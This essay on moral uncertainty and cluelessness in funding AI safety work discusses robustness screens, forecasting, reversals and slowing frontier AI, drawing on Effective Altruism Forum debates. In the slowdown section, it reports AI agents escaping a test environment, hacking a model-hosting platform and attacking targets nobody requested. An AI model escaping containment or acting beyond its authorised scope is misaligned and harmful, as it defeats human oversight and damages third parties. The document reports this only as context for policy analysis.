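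Some views rank options without assigning them numerical values. *Making decisions under moral uncertainty*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, gives the example of a Kantian theory that ranks lying below not lying but doesn't specify how much worse it is. For theories that only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues use a method modelled on voting. If the three views in the table had equal votes, the intervention would win three to nothing on the first forecast and two to one on the second.

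Some views only permit or forbid actions, and an intervention passes the screen on such a view if the view permits it. This makes the screen easier to pass in one respect, because a view that permits the intervention whatever its distant effects can't rule it out over a gloomy forecast. But if any view forbids the intervention, it fails, however much good it does on other views. At least one view must also provide a reason in favour of the intervention, because if every view merely permitted both it and doing nothing, passing the screen would give the funder no reason to act.

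Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, argues that an option's average choice-worthiness across moral theories is undefined, even on minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is. If he is right, a funder can't fall back on averaging when the theories aren't unanimous. But his argument doesn't support requiring unanimity either, because he concludes that every theory of decision under moral uncertainty has pathological results.

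### Whether survival is good

On the total view, survival was worth having under both forecasts in the example. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) make the best-known case that survival is worth having in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They think most of the value at stake is in futures where our descendants settle space. Those descendants will probably care about some things we value and some things we are neutral about, but they are very unlikely to value exactly the things we think are bad. If they can shape the world as they like, the result should be good on balance. Efforts to prevent extinction also tend to promote peace and international coordination, which have other benefits. If we go extinct, aliens or an uncontrolled AI might settle the universe instead and do worse.

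They are much less sure when they extrapolate from the present. In their model, a space-settling civilisation like ours has positive expected value if they weight each creature's welfare by its number of neurons, but negative expected value if they use the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth of a person's neurons counts for a millionth of a person on the first weighting and a thousandth on the second, so on the second the suffering of vast numbers of small wild animals outweighs human happiness. Nobody knows which weighting is right, and the question is partly moral.

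Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that preventing extinction ranges from neutral on some consequentialist views to extremely positive on others. The screen requires an improvement, so a neutral result fails it. They also concede that on views that give suffering much more weight than happiness, settling space may look bad even if the future is far happier than the present. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues argued in a reply that the expected value could be negative. People who weight suffering heavily often point out that on the total view, enough mildly pleasant lives can make up for any number of people in agony. Someone who finds that unacceptable has a reason, independent of any forecast, to doubt the total view.

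A view that seems to favor humanity's survival can also count against it. Many people think there is a limit to how good the future could be, and that a hundred billion happy, free people living in peace would come close to it. They therefore need not gamble such a future on a tiny chance of something vastly better. Forethought points out that there seems to be no matching limit on how bad the future could be, since ten times as many people in torment seems about ten times worse. With roughly 10²² star systems within reach, the worst possible future would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best one is good. Anyone who puts the chance of that future above one in 10²² must then conclude that humanity's survival is bad in expectation.

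In *Axiological Cluelessness*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Kruus (2025) asks what follows if we have no idea whether the long-run future is good on balance. He notes that the political and economic experts Philip Tetlock studied did little better than chance at forecasting five years ahead. Yet standard estimates of the future's value assume that the average life will remain good for 100 million to 10 billion years. Kruus finds it plausible that we are completely ignorant about a future that distant. Every utopia would then have an equally plausible dystopia, and the expected value of the long-run future would be zero.

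Giving the long-run future a value of exactly zero treats the problem as simple cluelessness, but the argument about what our descendants will value and the worry about small animals make it look like complex cluelessness. If the value were exactly zero, the interests of the eight billion people alive today would decide in favour of preventing extinction, whereas with a wide range of values around zero, the maximality rule would still give no ranking.

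Kruus also considers partial ignorance, using Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's model of a $250 billion health programme that cuts the century's risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. Five of the model's six estimates of the cost per year of life saved are below $100, which is about the cost for GiveWell's top charities. According to Kruus, the programme still beats those charities on four of the six estimates if we think the future life-years are just 50.1% likely to be good on balance.

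This figure appears to come from a mistake. Kruus's results match a calculation that uses the 99% of the risk that remains instead of the 1% that the programme removes. The fourth-cheapest estimate is $31, so it can rise only about threefold before it passes $100, and the expected net benefit must stay above 31% of the original. If the future life-years are either all good or all bad, the chance that they are good must be at least about 66%. If we spread the probability over mixed futures, as Kruus does, it must be at least about 81%. Correcting the mistake strengthens his case under complete ignorance, where none of the six estimates now beats the charities. But the programme is much more sensitive to partial ignorance than he reports.

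Kruus is right that the larger the future population, the less the probability of a good future has to exceed 50% to give a large positive expected value. With 10¹⁸ future lives, he finds that a 50.01% chance of a good future makes it worth 10¹⁴ happy lives in expectation, but by the same calculation a 49.99% chance makes it equally bad. A larger population therefore makes expected value more decisive for someone with a single estimate, but it doesn't bring people into agreement if reasonable estimates fall on both sides of 50%.

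### Making survival likelier or making it better

A funder who is unsure whether survival is good can try to improve the futures in which civilisation survives. Forethought separates the two effects with a formula. Let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid one, with b for the baseline and x for the intervention. If a catastrophe counts as zero, the intervention is worth

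(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

The first term is its *existential impact*, which comes from making survival more likely, and the second is its *trajectory impact*, which comes from making the future better if we survive.

Reducing the risk of extinction can conflict with making the future better if we survive. Forethought imagines a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from engineered diseases from 1% to zero, but would be authoritarian enough to lower the value of the future by 5%. If the future is worth 100, the existential impact is +1 and the trajectory impact is −5, so the government does more harm than good.

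Much AI safety work is of the second kind. Greaves and MacAskill point out that in many scenarios where AI systems lock in their values, a long-lasting civilisation exists either way. Trying to give it better values makes sense even if a future with no civilisation would be better still. In *Discussion Thread* (2025), a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, Owen Cotton-Barratt says that existential risk from AI is almost entirely about the value of futures in which "we" survive, even if all the humans die. So doubts about whether survival is good weaken the case for the deception test less than the case for deflecting an asteroid. But the foundation still has to know which civilisation would be better, and DiGiovanni doubts that anyone knows this.

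Suppose the original intervention raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81%, and a second intervention removes one unit of suffering from every surviving future but does not affect people alive now. The table shows scores for the second intervention alone and for both together.

| Moral view | Less suffering, first forecast | Less suffering, second forecast | Both interventions, first forecast | Both interventions, second forecast |
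|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | +0.80 | +0.80 | +1.61 | +1.21 |
| Suffering-focused | +2.40 | +2.40 | +2.83 | +1.63 |
| Only people alive now | 0 | 0 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

Reducing suffering avoids the dispute about whether survival is good. But it gains nothing for people alive now, so it also fails the screen, though only by a tie. Preventing extinction does benefit people alive now. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that even someone who sees no value in creating happy people would regard 7.6 billion premature deaths as a great harm. *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), an invitation to another Forum debate, suggests asking whether any work to improve the future has such wide moral support.

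Both interventions together pass in all six cells, although neither passes alone. This is consistent with the shrinking result, which holds the options fixed and adds views. It suggests that a funder whose project fails on one view should look for something to add to it. But the example assumes that suffering can be reduced without making anything else worse. If the reduction also removed two units of happiness, it would be worth −0.8 on the total view and +0.8 on the suffering-focused one. Most real proposals to improve the future, such as granting legal rights to digital minds or dividing up space, involve tradeoffs that people with different values will judge differently.

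### A veto for every view on the list

Almost everyone accepts that unanimity is enough to settle a choice. *Accounting for Context* (2026), a paper on giving AI systems moral guidance, states this as the *weak Pareto principle*: if one act ranks above another on every theory a person takes seriously, her overall ranking should agree. The screen goes further, because an intervention passes only if the views are unanimous. A single view can therefore block an intervention whether the funder thinks that view is 1% or 50% likely, and whether the loss on that view is 0.001 or 1,000.

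The result then depends on which views are on the list. Nobody would include a view on which suffering is good, because it would block nearly every attempt to help anyone. The obvious reason to exclude it is that it is implausible. But if plausibility matters enough to exclude a view, it seems odd for it to stop mattering among the views that remain. A defender of the screen can rightly reply that any claim about what all reasonable people could accept has to draw a line somewhere, but in the example, moving the line slightly, from a suffering weight of 1.6 to 1.7, changes the result.

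Averaging can be abused in a different way, by adding an unlikely view with extreme scores. Suppose we add a view with a weight of 1% on which the intervention scores −100 on both forecasts. The average falls from +0.14 to about −0.86, so a view that the funder almost certainly rejects now determines what she does. Forethought describes how someone might escalate this by considering a theory on which the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than typical ones, then another on which they are a hundred thousand times better, then ten billion. It would be unreasonable to be a hundred times less confident at each step, so the most extreme theory always dominates the average. The screen is easier still for a single view to control, because any negative score is enough, however small.

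It seems fair to require unanimity before calling an intervention robustly good, because anyone who calls it that is telling people with other values that they have no reason to object. Requiring unanimity before acting is much less reasonable. A funder who waits for it will do nothing, even though doing nothing is worse than the intervention in five of the six cells in the original table. If she has considered the suffering-focused view and still finds it unconvincing, she can fund the project on her own judgment, but she shouldn't tell people who hold that view that the project is good by their standards.

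## Whether past experience tells us about effects we have not thought of

A funder who acts on her own judgment, even though people with other values would object, still has to decide how far to trust it. Her estimate of a project covers only the effects she has thought of. DiGiovanni's empirical premise is that the effects she has missed could reverse the result, and that she can't tell from anything she knows whether they will. His critics think she can learn something about this from experience. Some say that unknown effects cancel out, or that they resemble the known ones. Others would rely on strategies that have worked before, or on arguments simple enough to leave little room for mistakes.

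### Whether unknown effects cancel out

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that someone who has no idea what surprises are coming, and no reason to think they will favour either answer, should expect her estimate to change more in future but leave it unchanged for now. DiGiovanni's summary groups this with MacAskill's remark that the good and harm an act might do by changing who is born cancel out. MacAskill was talking about effects that Greaves treats as cases of simple cluelessness, so his remark doesn't commit him to the same view of an AI project's unknown effects.

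Dickens defends cancelling with a story about Alice, who has two hidden piles of heavy objects and asks which weighs more. She is right-handed, which might make the right pile bigger, but English speakers think from left to right, which might favour the left. Neither reason seems stronger, so Dickens expects the piles to balance on average. Buhler asks what Dickens would say if a light wind were blowing dust from one pile to the other. If the earlier reasons really cancelled, the dust should decide the answer. That seems fine for Alice's piles, where the other reasons are feeble, but it is much harder to accept when the conflicting reasons are weighty, as in the dispute over whether a pause in AI development would prevent or cause a disaster.

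DiGiovanni's main objection is that the undiscovered effects can't stay balanced once one of them is discovered. Suppose the foundation assumes that the undiscovered effects of its deception test are equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 in total, so their expected value is 0. It then discovers a new worry about the test. This may be a sign that there are more worries to find. But critics may look hardest for faults in otherwise promising projects, in which case the discovery is a good sign about the remaining effects. The table shows how the expected value of the remaining effects depends on how likely the foundation was to notice the worry in the +10 and −10 cases.

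| Chance of noticing the worry if the rest is bad | Chance of noticing it if the rest is good | Expected value of the rest afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | −2 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | +1 |

The remaining effects still cancel only if the two chances are exactly equal. The foundation has no reason to think they are, so DiGiovanni is right that exact symmetry is hard to maintain. But the imbalance in this example is small. If the test's known effects, including the new worry, are worth +7, the total is between +5 and +8, and the foundation should still fund the test.

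The discovery matters more if the unknown effects are much larger than the known ones. If they are worth +1,000 or −1,000 instead, the same chances mean their expected value could be anywhere from −200 to +100, and the known +7 makes little difference. So the broken symmetry alone can't establish cluelessness. DiGiovanni's argument also needs his claim that missing considerations could change the value of the whole future, and it needs discoveries to be fairly informative about the effects that remain unknown. If the two chances differed by only one part in a thousand, even stakes of 1,000 would produce an imbalance of less than 1.

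Robi Rahman, commenting on DiGiovanni's summary, thinks the objection defeats itself, because if a discovery shows which way our estimates are biased, we can correct them and act on the result. DiGiovanni answers that the discovery supports corrections in several directions, and that not knowing which correction to make is different from having none to make. In the table, someone who finds −2 and +1 equally reasonable could average them and subtract half a unit. DiGiovanni would call that choice arbitrary, so the dispute about cancelling becomes the older dispute about exact probabilities.

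Another commenter on *AMA* asks a question that doesn't depend on that dispute. DiGiovanni doubts symmetry for general reasons about how people discover considerations, so the commenter asks whether the spread those reasons justify is limited by how much biases in that process could plausibly matter. This seems the right question. DiGiovanni had already pointed out that a person can have general reasons to deny symmetry without being able to name two unequal possibilities, but that doesn't establish how large the inequality is.

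### From known effects to unknown ones

The foundation could assume that unknown effects resemble the known ones, rather than that they cancel. If most considerations on its list favour the deception test, most of the missing ones probably do too. The list may be a biased sample, but a defender of this approach can say that the foundation knows of no bias strong enough to reverse the result. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing the direction of a bias is no reason to treat it as zero.

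We can work out how strong the bias would have to be to hide an even split. Suppose eight of the ten considerations on the list favour the test, and all considerations matter equally. If the foundation notices favourable considerations twice as easily as unfavourable ones, favourable considerations still outnumber unfavourable ones two to one in the full set. The full set is evenly split only if favourable considerations are four times as easy to notice. That would be a strong bias, but it is possible for people who want the project to succeed.

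The assumption that all considerations matter equally is harder to defend. A single missing consideration, such as the possibility of a million-year dictatorship, could outweigh everything on the list, and a count of eight to two would then be nearly useless. Extrapolation is therefore more reliable when the effects are of similar size, as they usually are when a city compares bus routes, than when one effect might dominate the rest.

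### The altruist of 1800

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, suggests learning from people who faced the same difficulty long ago. He imagines an effective altruist in 1800, who couldn't have foreseen nuclear weapons or computers but might have guessed that world peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and institutions that benefit everyone were important. Promoting these may have been close to the best thing that person could do, which suggests that doing so is still among the best options today.

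DiGiovanni accepts this as weak evidence. He thinks we can explain why peace and reflection would have helped over the following two centuries, when human welfare depended mainly on social and economic forces acting on human biology. But the total value of the future may depend on quite different things, such as how superintelligent systems settle space. A strategy that worked under the old conditions might have no effect or do harm under the new ones.

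The historical success is also less clear than it looks. DiGiovanni notes that stable, prosperous societies developed factory farming, so the altruist of 1800 may have harmed animals. Some dictators reflected on ambitious philosophical ideas and took up utopian ideologies. Whether reflection succeeded also depends on the goal. Modern philosophy may have been good for human welfare, but it was a disaster by the standards of someone who wanted to save immortal souls. To apply the lesson, a funder has to decide which of these past goals most resembles her own.

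The method looks worse when we consider an earlier altruist. Greaves and MacAskill, whom Ben West quotes on *AMA*, imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future. These people would probably not have thought of the benefits of science, and might have tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by violence. Tomasik's altruist does well partly because we know what happened next and can credit him with the right guesses. A fairer test would take the strategies people chose at the time, including those that now embarrass us, and count how many turned out well.

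One could argue that past success should decide the matter if it is even slightly informative and the other considerations cancel out. But DiGiovanni denies that they cancel out.

### Short arguments and long ones

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, prefers simple arguments to complicated ones. An argument that depends on five claims about the future fails if any of them is false. The argument that economic progress or better information is generally valuable seems to need fewer claims, so it may hold even if our picture of the future is badly wrong.

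DiGiovanni agrees that each effect becomes less likely as the argument for it gets longer. But he argues it doesn't follow that long chains of effects matter little in total, because there may be so many of them. Suppose each step in a chain has a 0.5 chance of holding and each effect can lead to three others. Then there are three possible effects one step away, nine at two steps and 27 at three, and the expected numbers that occur are 1.5, 2.25 and about 3.4. If each effect could lead to only one other, the expected numbers would be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and Christiano's rule would work well.

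A funder can ignore the longer causal chains if they are few, if each is very unlikely, or if their good and bad results average out. Relying on the third condition turns the appeal to simplicity into another argument that effects cancel out. DiGiovanni doubts that any of the three conditions holds when there are effects we have not thought of.

We also can't use simplicity to choose between short arguments. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, faster technological growth makes people happier in the next few years because they are richer, but more farmed animals suffer because richer people eat more meat. Both arguments are short and both effects seem likely, so the funder still has to compare the sizes of the effects. Christiano's rule is good advice about which claims to believe, but it would be good advice about total consequences only if we had some other reason to think that the effects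 we can trace in a step or two are most of what matters.

### What forecasting records cover

Lewis thinks our forecasting record gives us a reason to trust our guesses about the long run. He has forecast legislation, elections, property prices and whether people would stay in office, and says he knew very little about any of them. His average *Brier score*, which is based on the squared error of each forecast, was about 0.23, while the median forecaster on the same questions scored about 0.32 (lower is better). Someone who always said 50% would score 0.5 on the version of the score that fits his figures, which adds up the squared errors for both answers to a yes-or-no question. So people who know little about a subject can do substantially better than chance.

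Research on experts is more mixed. Kruus cites Philip Tetlock's finding that political experts did little better than chance, but Tetlock also identified a small group who did somewhat better than the rest. His later forecasting tournaments identified "superforecasters", people with unusually good records. The tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts make better judgments, so they needed questions that events would settle quickly.

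Tetlock and his colleagues have also studied much longer forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists estimated the chances of certain changes in world politics over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists did better than generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where specialists had no advantage in the shorter forecasts. Expertise can therefore help with forecasts decades ahead, but only on some questions, and an advantage in short-term forecasts is a hint about which ones.

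Recent AI forecasts have underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters, found in 2026 that its median expert had forecast a score of 14% on a hard coding benchmark on which a model has scored 33%. An error like this could easily affect a grant. If the foundation expects its deception test to be ready two years before companies build dangerous systems, faster progress might make the test too late. But the error is about how fast systems improve, so the foundation can't use it to predict whether a test that was ready in time would make companies more careful or more careless.

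A funder can use records of past forecasts to improve her predictions of near-term steps. She can find out who forecasts AI progress well, how far off they tend to be and in which direction, and widen or shift her estimates accordingly. If a lock-in event is near, near-term steps may be most of what she has to predict to estimate her grant's influence on it.

The records can't be used to test her judgment about which lasting future is better, or about effects that continue for a million years. The longest forecasts in Tetlock's study cover 25 years. Forecasters are also scored only on predicting what happens, whereas whether a grant's overall effect is good or bad depends on how what happens compares with what would have happened without it. Waiting wouldn't solve this problem, because even someone alive in a million years could observe only what did happen.

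Dickens thinks this asks too much. He describes a spectrum from dice through geopolitics to the far future, with no point at which forecasting suddenly becomes impossible. Nobody had direct evidence in 2025 that superforecasters would do well on questions about 2027, yet it was reasonable to expect them to. The comparison is a little unfair, because we have seen forecasting skill carry over from one year to the next many times, but never from elections to the total consequences of an act.

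DiGiovanni also points out that our intuitions about total consequences might reliably reflect something other than the truth, such as which ideas we happened to encounter. Suppose a funder's guesses about near-term questions are right 60% of the time. If the same skill applies to the sign of a project's total effects, those guesses are right 60% of the time too. If it doesn't, they might be right only 50% of the time, like a coin toss, or her biases might mislead her so that they are right only 40% of the time. In the coin-toss case, even a small chance that her skill carries over puts her above 50%. In the other case, the chance of carrying over must itself be above 50%, since

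0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5.

Lewis's argument therefore needs both the observation that skill might carry over and some reason to think that, where it doesn't, our guesses are useless rather than misleading.

### The history of reversals

DiGiovanni argues that altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that made a seemingly good project look bad, so we should expect more such discoveries. He calls this a *pessimistic induction*. His most important example for AI is early publicity about the risk that advanced AI poses to humanity. He says this publicity presumably seemed robustly good to the people behind it, but it may also have encouraged people to build powerful AI by drawing attention to it.

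West disputes this on *AMA*. He asks for a case in which people's estimates fell in a narrow range on one side of zero, then moved to a narrow range on the other side when they learned of a new consideration. He thinks early publicity doesn't qualify because most people involved probably had wide ranges that included both harm and benefit. They also knew that publicity could do harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "attention hazard" in 2011, and West remembers someone at a 2015 conference telling him that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did more harm than good for this reason. West concludes that if publicity did backfire, people misjudged a risk they already knew about.

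DiGiovanni thinks West's standard is too high. He calls a verdict "robust" if it doesn't depend on arbitrary choices about what people might be missing, and he believes most early advocates considered their work robustly positive in that sense, however uncertain they were. A change from a wide range centred above zero to a wide range centred below it would still show that the earlier verdict was fragile. He adds that people may have had the general idea that publicity might backfire but given it too little weight because they hadn't pictured the specific ways it could happen.

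This reply has some force, since a vague warning is easy to discount. But it makes the claim of unawareness very hard to refute. After almost any mistake about a known risk, we could say that the person hadn't imagined it in enough detail. To tell whether early advocates failed to imagine the harm in enough detail or misjudged a risk they understood, we would need to know what they wrote about attention hazards before the harm appeared, and whether a fuller description would have changed their minds. West and DiGiovanni mostly rely on their impressions of what people thought.

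DiGiovanni's clearest example is campaigns against eating beef. Many people who cared about animals presumably thought these campaigns were good until they learned that people who give up beef often eat more chicken or fish. Because those animals are much smaller, the change can mean more animals living in bad conditions. This example comes closer to what West asked for, but West thinks he first saw the argument in a 2007 post by Tomasik, so it isn't a recent surprise to everyone in the field.

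West's experience suggests the opposite. When he joined effective altruism, people talked a lot about finding the next overlooked cause or crucial consideration. They searched, and he thinks most of what they discuss today is a more precise version of what they discussed in 2016. He allows that they may have searched badly, or that the next great surprise may still be coming. Another participant, mal_graham, replies that a young movement is the wrong place to look for such surprises, and gives the example of Chinese alchemists who helped to develop gunpowder while seeking eternal life and could hardly have imagined modern war. West accepts that future reversals may occur even if past ones are hard to find, but he thinks such stories are weaker than they seem, because studies of how long historical effects last generally find less persistence than one might imagine.

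New considerations can also support an earlier choice. Iceland's early choice of hydropower over coal, for example, looks better now that people know about coal's effect on the climate. The induction has a gap here because people tend to retell the reversals. To estimate how often new considerations change a verdict, we would also have to count the ones that confirmed it.

Even a high rate of reversals needn't make a best guess useless. Let f be the chance that each major new consideration reverses the current verdict, and n the number still to come. If the reversals are independent, the chance that the final verdict differs from today's is

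(1 − (1 − 2f)ⁿ) ÷ 2.

If f is 0.1, the chance of ending up with the opposite verdict is 24% after three more considerations and about 49% after twenty. It never reaches 50% as long as each consideration is more likely to leave the verdict alone than to reverse it. So for someone with exact probabilities, a long history of reversals is a reason to hold today's verdict very weakly, but it is still the better bet. DiGiovanni can reply that nobody knows f or n, and that the size of each effect matters as well as its direction. His conclusion then depends on allowing values of f both above and below 0.5, and the examples so far don't justify including the values above it.

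### Thinking until the answer settles

West also proposes a way to estimate how many reversals remain. In *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, he observes that the argument about beef often contains no new facts. A person may already know that people who give up beef eat more chicken, and that chickens are small, but not have put these facts together. West attributes this to a shortage of computation and doesn't think it is a reason to suspend judgment.

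Let v be the amount by which she currently ranks one act above another, and R the total squared change she expects in v if she keeps thinking. If she can't predict the direction of those changes, as West assumes, a standard result in probability theory called Cantelli's inequality implies that the chance of unlimited reflection reversing her ranking is at most

1 ÷ (1 + v² ÷ R).

Suppose the foundation rates funding the deception test 6 units above declining. Its last three rounds of thought changed this figure by 8, 4 and 2 units, and it expects later changes to keep halving, to 1, then 0.5, then 0.25. The squares of those future changes add up to about 1.33. The chance that they reverse the ranking is therefore at most 1 ÷ (1 + 36 ÷ 1.33), or under 4%, which is low enough for the foundation to stop thinking and act.

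The answer depends on the expectation that changes will keep shrinking. If the foundation also thinks there is a 1% chance that some consideration will move the figure by 100 in either direction, R rises by 100 and the bound rises to about 74%. The chance of a reversal might still be low, but the bound no longer guarantees it.

West expects the changes to shrink because people usually think of the most important considerations first. Someone choosing between two AI safety projects asks early how quickly each could finish, and only much later which one her friend Bob would find cooler. West admits that Bob's opinion might turn out to matter most, for instance if he becomes a powerful politician. West claims that people can tell which considerations are most important according to their own picture of the world, which may be wrong.

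He compares this to Stockfish, a leading chess program, which searches for longer when its choice of best move keeps changing. In his example, the program switches moves on the 16th round of search, switches back on the 18th and stops on the 20th, once its choice has held for three rounds. Pedro Afonso objects that such programs rely on rules learned from huge numbers of games, and can fail badly in unfamiliar positions. West replies that the inequality holds without any assumption about how familiar the position is, but he concedes that the estimate of R requires one. That concession matters a great deal because nobody can tune an estimate of R for the far future the way programmers can tune a chess program, by checking whether it wins.

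West's account also fits only some kinds of unawareness. Steele and Stefánsson count as unawareness both a momentary failure to think of something familiar and the lack of any concept of a thing. More reflection might have revealed the problem with giving up beef, but it would not have given someone in 1800 the concept of an electron. West accepts that his method covers only what a person could work out from the information she has, and he thinks the most convincing reversals came from facts nobody knew at the time. He would treat such unknown facts as ordinary uncertainty, but DiGiovanni says we can't do that with a possibility nobody can describe.

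DiGiovanni, replying to a different entry that made a similar assumption about unpredictable changes, says that a new consideration can have an ambiguous direction because it raises the estimate under one reasonable probability function and lowers it under another. Under each function separately, the person still can't predict which way her estimate will move. West's inequality can then hold for every function without ranking the acts. For example, the foundation might be nearly certain that more thought would leave one estimate at about +6 and another at about −4. West has a good answer to the worry that a single estimate will keep changing sign, but it doesn't resolve a disagreement between estimates that have settled.

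### Evidence that would narrow the range

Researchers could gather some of this evidence by choosing a set of past projects without knowing how they turned out, listing the considerations that people discovered later, and recording whether each one strengthened, weakened or reversed the original case. They could then use the rate of reversal instead of relying on competing memories of early AI publicity. If reversals were rare, that would undermine the pessimistic induction. If they were common, funders would have reason to use much wider estimates than most do now.

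DiGiovanni suggests testing forecasting methods in fields where people have discovered crucial considerations at different rates. If a method's accuracy declines only slowly as such discoveries become more common, we have some reason to trust it on a subject where they may be very common. If every method fails when such discoveries are frequent, Lewis's hope that forecasting skill carries over to such a subject looks much weaker.

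Evidence about the near-term steps can also settle part of a particular case. For example, a study of how companies used earlier safety tests might rule out every function that puts the deception test's chance of helping at or below the break-even point. On every remaining function, funding the test would then be better than declining, considering only the test's known effects.

That would still leave its effects on the far future, where DiGiovanni thinks the obstacle is mostly a lack of theory. He told West on *AMA* that people could stop being clueless about the far future without observing it, if they had a good enough theory of what drives it and could use that theory to make calculations. He expects this to be extremely hard, but guesses that we are slightly better placed than people were centuries ago, since we can watch advanced AI develop. More capable AI systems might eventually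 provide the theory, unless some of the relevant facts concern parts of reality that no one can ever get information about.

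## Six AI interventions put to the test

Until someone gathers that evidence, a funder has to judge each AI project by its intended effects and known risks. She can apply the robustness screen or a weaker rule discussed in *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness*, an Effective Altruism Forum post. Under the weaker rule, she picks a *domain* (a natural-seeming group of beneficiaries or kind of outcome). She may act if she can justifiably expect to do good overall in that domain and can also expect no large side effects of unclear sign in other domains that are about as speculative.

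We can call this the *domain rule*. Paying for bednets satisfies it because the donor has good evidence about the effects on children at risk of malaria, while the effects she can't weigh are in the distant future and far more speculative. The post's author is suspicious of the rule as a principle of impartial altruism, because judgments about which groups are natural and which effects are speculative are subjective.

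### Technical safety research

Technical safety research is meant to reduce the risk that people lose control of AI systems. DiGiovanni worries that it could also speed up AI development, or make companies so confident in their control measures that they take greater risks. Safety researchers disagree about how often it backfires. In 2025, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah argued about this in comments on a post by Neel Nanda, who had proposed a more pragmatic approach to *interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside AI models.

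Ngo said that only about two parts of AI safety seemed robustly good to him: mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations a trained model performs, and agent foundations, a mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals. He was unsure whether much of the rest, including evaluations, training models on human ratings and nearly all governance work, was good, bad or neutral. He wants research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and would let us know in advance that a solution will work. He thinks engineering-style work that doesn't meet this standard would need luck to reduce the risk, and could easily do harm.

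Shah replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from engineering. He accepted that any part of the field has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but thought that engineering-style work as a whole substantially reduces the risk in expectation. He said that if Ngo objected to any action that might backfire, their real disagreement was about decision theory.

Shah also pictures the chance of avoiding catastrophe as an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which is nearly flat when success is almost impossible or almost certain and steep in between. Ngo puts the chance of catastrophe below 50%, so Shah would expect many ordinary improvements to help. The slope of a standard logistic curve is p(1 − p), where p is the current chance of success. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.01, so the same small improvement raises the chance of success about 25 times as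 much when p is 0.5.

But a push in the wrong direction also moves it 25 times as far. Our position on the curve affects how much the research matters, but we still need to know which way it pushes. Shah acknowledges that his argument could fail if people have almost no ability to tell which changes are improvements.

If Ngo's doubts are reasonable, engineering-style research fails the screen, because P then includes probability functions under which this research does more harm than good. Interpretability and agent foundations avoid Ngo's objection but not DiGiovanni's. Understanding AI models better could help someone build more powerful ones, and reducing the risk of AI takeover is an improvement only if a future run by humans is better than one run by AI. People with a suffering-focused view are the most likely to deny that it is, because humans might take farmed and wild animals into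 space, whereas an AI system with no interest in animals would not.

Under the domain rule, the donor could choose people alive now as her domain. A disaster caused by faster AI development would kill the same people the research is meant to protect, so she has to count that risk, but she only has to compare it with the research's benefits over a few decades. She may fund engineering work if she finds Shah more convincing, but she should fund only interpretability and theory if she finds Ngo more convincing.

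### Slowing frontier development

A slowdown would give researchers and governments more time to make AI safe. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included senior executives. According to the text that thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, but they didn't ask for an immediate one.

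The signatories say competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by competing, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if nobody did. A company can still pause briefly. Axios reports that OpenAI paused its training after its agents escaped from a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

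In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gives two reasons: AI systems have begun to speed up the development of their successors, and OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to learn much from. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

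Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate with each other, and democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Chen reports in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* that Amodei also wants stronger controls on chip exports to China, and that he calls the possibility that China might not slow down his "toughest dilemma".

Critics of the plan disagree about how it would backfire. President Trump says a slowdown would let China catch up, TechRadar reports in *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, and Leavy (2026) agrees in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The *Global Times*, a state-backed Chinese newspaper, warns that shutting China out would make people more likely to lose control of AI. *China Daily*, another state newspaper, argues that treating AI as a zero-sum race makes it harder to cooperate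 on the risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

These critics have an obvious interest in the outcome, and they describe how a slowdown could backfire without measuring how likely that is. To see what the answer depends on, suppose the leading companies have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe at their present speed and a 6% chance if they slow down, and a less careful rival has a 20% chance if it takes the lead. Let k be the probability that a slowdown hands the rival the lead. The total risk after a slowdown is

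0.06 × (1 − k) + 0.20 × k.

The slowdown reduces the risk only if k is below about 0.29. Export controls are meant to keep k low. But if the *Global Times* is right that isolation makes the rival more dangerous, and its risk rises from 20% to 30%, the slowdown helps only if k is below about 0.17. Export controls meant to address Trump's worry could therefore worsen the danger the *Global Times* warns about.

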